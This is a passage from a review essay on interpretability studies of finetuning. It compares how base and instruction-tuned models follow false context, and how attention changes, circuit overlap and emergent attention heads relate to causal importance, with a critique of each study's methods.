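Base and instruction-tuned models differed much less when the falsehood came in a coherent passage, such as one about Messi joining the NBA. Context-following fell from 98.3% in the base model to 95.4% in the instruction-tuned one for Llama, from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen, and from 99.7% to 99.2% for Gemma.

*Rewired or Gated?* interprets the drop on single sentences as well-calibrated scepticism, since the sentence is false and offers no evidence. But the passage about the NBA is just as false, and a model that has learned which sport Messi plays should reject it too. If the drop does reflect scepticism, the few invented details in the passage are enough to overcome it.

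A base model that writes "basketball" may simply be copying its prompt, because when a text starts repeating a sentence, the most likely continuation is to finish the repetition, whether or not the sentence is true. Instruction tuning may have weakened this tendency. The coherent prompts state the false answer three to five times and end with a question, so repetition or the question format could explain why they work better. The researchers also gave the instruction-tuned models plain text without a chat template, which is not how people normally use them.

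Goyal and colleagues' models also came to rely less on coherent passages, but this reliance fell from a peak during training, so comparing only the endpoints would miss the decline. Scores near 100% at both endpoints also leave little room to detect a difference.

Their decline on the quotations was a loss, since those prompts contain no claim to doubt. Whether the decline on single false sentences was also a loss depends on what else the model rejects. If it accepted short statements about things it hasn't learned and rejected only false statements that contradict what it has learned, this would be useful. If it also rejected short, correct updates to outdated facts, users would be worse off. The researchers mention this risk for systems that retrieve documents, but they tested only false statements.

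### Layers where attention changes and layers that matter

Kovaleva and colleagues saw large attention changes in BERT's last layers and inferred that those layers encode task-specific features. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the parts of a model that change more during finetuning also have more causal effect on its output, in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They finetuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation.

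They measured the change in attention by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If a token's weights are α_j before finetuning and α′_j afterwards,

KL = Σ_j α_j log(α_j / α′_j)

They averaged the divergence over tokens, examples and the heads of each layer. The divergence is 0.025 when the weights change from 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09 to 0.86, 0.05 and 0.09, and 0.041 for the reverse change. The measure counts each token in proportion to its weight before finetuning, so it responds more when a token loses most of its attention than when a token that had little attention gains some. It also doesn't include value vectors, so a shift to or from the attention sink can dominate it.

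The average divergences for Llama-3.2-1B were surprisingly large, at about 7 to 10, compared with 0 to 1 for Llama-2-7B. If a head had put all its weight on one token, a divergence of 7 would mean that the token kept less than 1% of it. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models need to change less. A change in the attention sink or a measurement error could also produce such large values.

They measured importance with edge attribution patching. An edge connects the output of one part of the model to the input of a later part. The direct test is to remove each edge and measure the change in the loss, but *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) points out that this requires separate runs for every edge, which is impractical in a large model. The graphs in *Rewired or Gated?* have between 87,000 and 390,000 edges.

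Edge attribution patching estimates all these effects together. The researchers run the model on a normal input x and on a corrupted input x′ that lacks the relevant information, such as a film review with "tedious" masked. If M is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer, and a is what passes along the edge, the score is

score = | average over inputs of (a(x) − a(x′)) · ∂M/∂a |

If masking the word changes *a* by 2 units, and each unit in that direction adds 0.3 to *M*, the score for that input is 0.6.

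The estimate assumes that M changes along a straight line. Suppose M equals tanh(a), which levels off as a grows, and a is 3 with the word and 0 without it. The true effect is almost 1, but the gradient at 3 gives an estimate of 0.03. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. With five points, the estimate rises to 0.70. *Rewired or Gated?* used this refinement for edges, but Li and colleagues used the plain version. Their formula also averages across inputs before it takes the absolute value, so an edge that helps on half the inputs and hurts on the other half can score zero.

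Li and colleagues checked the scores by replacing the values of the 400 highest-scoring edges with their values on corrupted inputs. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. The method finds edges that matter, but the damage from random edges suggests that the intervention disrupts the model wherever it is applied.

The important edges were concentrated in a few layers, often not the layers where attention had changed most. Li and colleagues call the relationship between edge importance and attention change weak, but they base this on plots by layer and give no correlation coefficient.

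This is a good reason not to treat a large change in attention as a sign of importance. It doesn't show that the attention changes contributed little to the improvement, because the scores reflect everything the finetuned model depends on, including abilities it had before finetuning. A layer can be essential for recognising a negative review and hardly change. Measuring what the changes contributed requires undoing them, as Perlman and colleagues did when they restored the original attention matrices in parts of their search ranker.

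### Stronger circuits and changed connections

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, came closer to measuring what finetuning contributes. Each of their prompts listed the contents of seven boxes, and the model had to say what was in one of them. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B, then tested the same heads in three finetuned versions by replacing the outputs of all other heads with averages and leaving the feed-forward layers intact.

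| Model | Finetuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all parameters | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size scored at most 1%. In the two models trained on arithmetic, the original circuit alone was more accurate than the whole of Llama-7B, so finetuning had improved it, but it didn't reach the full models' 82%. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in those two models from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original ones.

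The heads do the same jobs in every model. Some compute the right box's position in the list, others pass that position on, and a last group uses it to retrieve the object. To locate the improvement, Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of selected heads from a finetuned model into Llama-7B while both processed the same prompt. Copying the outputs of the heads that retrieve the object was enough to bring Llama-7B up to the finetuned model's accuracy. The improvement therefore reaches the answer through these heads, but some of it may originate in earlier layers, because changes there also affect the copied outputs.

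Llama-7B could already do this task fairly well. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead chose arithmetic tasks that their models did badly before finetuning. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, for example, full finetuning raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy from 18.3% to 79.2%. At each checkpoint, they kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit, where edges are the connections between nodes (attention heads and feed-forward layers). Edges entered and left the circuit at two to three times the rate of nodes.

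Part of this difference comes from how nodes and edges are counted. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, so a head can lose nine of its ten edges and still count as unchanged. Edges would probably change more than nodes even if training altered the scores at random.

The changed edges seem to carry useful information. Wang and colleagues finetuned the model again with LoRA, giving more trainable parameters to the five layers whose edges had changed most. On all five types of task, this scored 0.5 to 10.5 points higher than giving the extra parameters to five random layers. Li and colleagues compared importance with changes in attention weights, while Wang and colleagues tracked changes in the importance scores themselves, so the two results don't conflict.

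### New heads after training for reasoning

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, report a larger change after training models to write out long chains of reasoning. They compared the circuits of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and several models trained from it, building the circuits from problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The original model's circuit had 56 heads. They call a head emergent if it is in the trained model's circuit but not in the original's.

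| Training | Emergent heads |
| --- | --- |
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 32 |
| Finetuning on worked solutions | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same collection of problems | 19 |
| Reinforcement learning on GSM8K | 20 |

The two training methods also differed in when heads joined the circuit. During finetuning on worked solutions, about half of the emergent heads appeared within 100 steps, and most stayed. During reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, heads entered and left the circuit throughout, and the number of new ones rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues describe this as a search that tries out heads and drops those that don't help.

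That interpretation rests only on a correlation. The learning rate in the main finetuning run was 40 times the rate in the main reinforcement learning run, which could account for some of the difference in the number of heads. The pattern also held only partly in Llama-3.2-1B, where reinforcement learning activated many more heads after step 500.

The prompts are a bigger problem for the claim that these heads are new. Park and colleagues built each circuit by contrasting two styles of answer to the same problem. For the original model, the normal input contained its own direct style and the corrupted input contained the reasoning model's style. For the trained model, they swapped the two. A head could therefore count as emergent because it responds to phrases such as "Okay, so I have this problem", even if it doesn't help solve the problem.

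The ablations give mixed support. Setting some of the emergent heads to zero in the smaller distilled model lowered its score on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) from 66.2% to 59.0%. Removing heads found only in the original model's circuit lowered it further, to 53.0%. In the distilled model with seven billion parameters, removing emergent heads raised the 2024 AIME score from 40.0% to 53.3%, a difference of only four problems out of 30.

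Removing about ten of the heads that emerged during finetuning on worked solutions often brought scores close to zero. But in the smaller distilled model, removing heads from a circuit for trivia questions also reduced every score to zero, so some heads may be necessary for producing coherent text at all. A comparison with random heads from the same layers, like the one in *Rewired or Gated?*, would have helped to distinguish heads that matter specifically for solving the problems from heads that the model needs to write coherently.

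The emergent heads also contributed to the model's performance before training. When Park and colleagues removed reasoning heads from the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, its AMC score fell from 38.5% to 35.6%, almost as far as when they removed heads from the model's own circuit (34.2%). These training methods don't add heads to the network. A head counts as "new" when its importance crosses a threshold, so a small increase can be enough.

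The thresholds explain much of the apparent disagreement between these studies. About two thirds of the original heads stayed in the circuit after distillation, so the overlap is roughly 37 out of 88 heads, or 0.42. For Prakash and colleagues' circuits, it is at most 72 out of 175, or 0.41. Both would fall in the range that *Rewired or Gated?* treats as undecided between gating and rewiring, although Prakash and colleagues concluded that finetuning strengthens existing mechanisms and Park and colleagues concluded that it creates new heads. *Rewired or Gated?* reports higher overlaps, but it mainly compares top-ten lists, which stay the same length however many other heads join the circuit. Its results therefore don't rule out that instruction tuning recruited many weaker heads.
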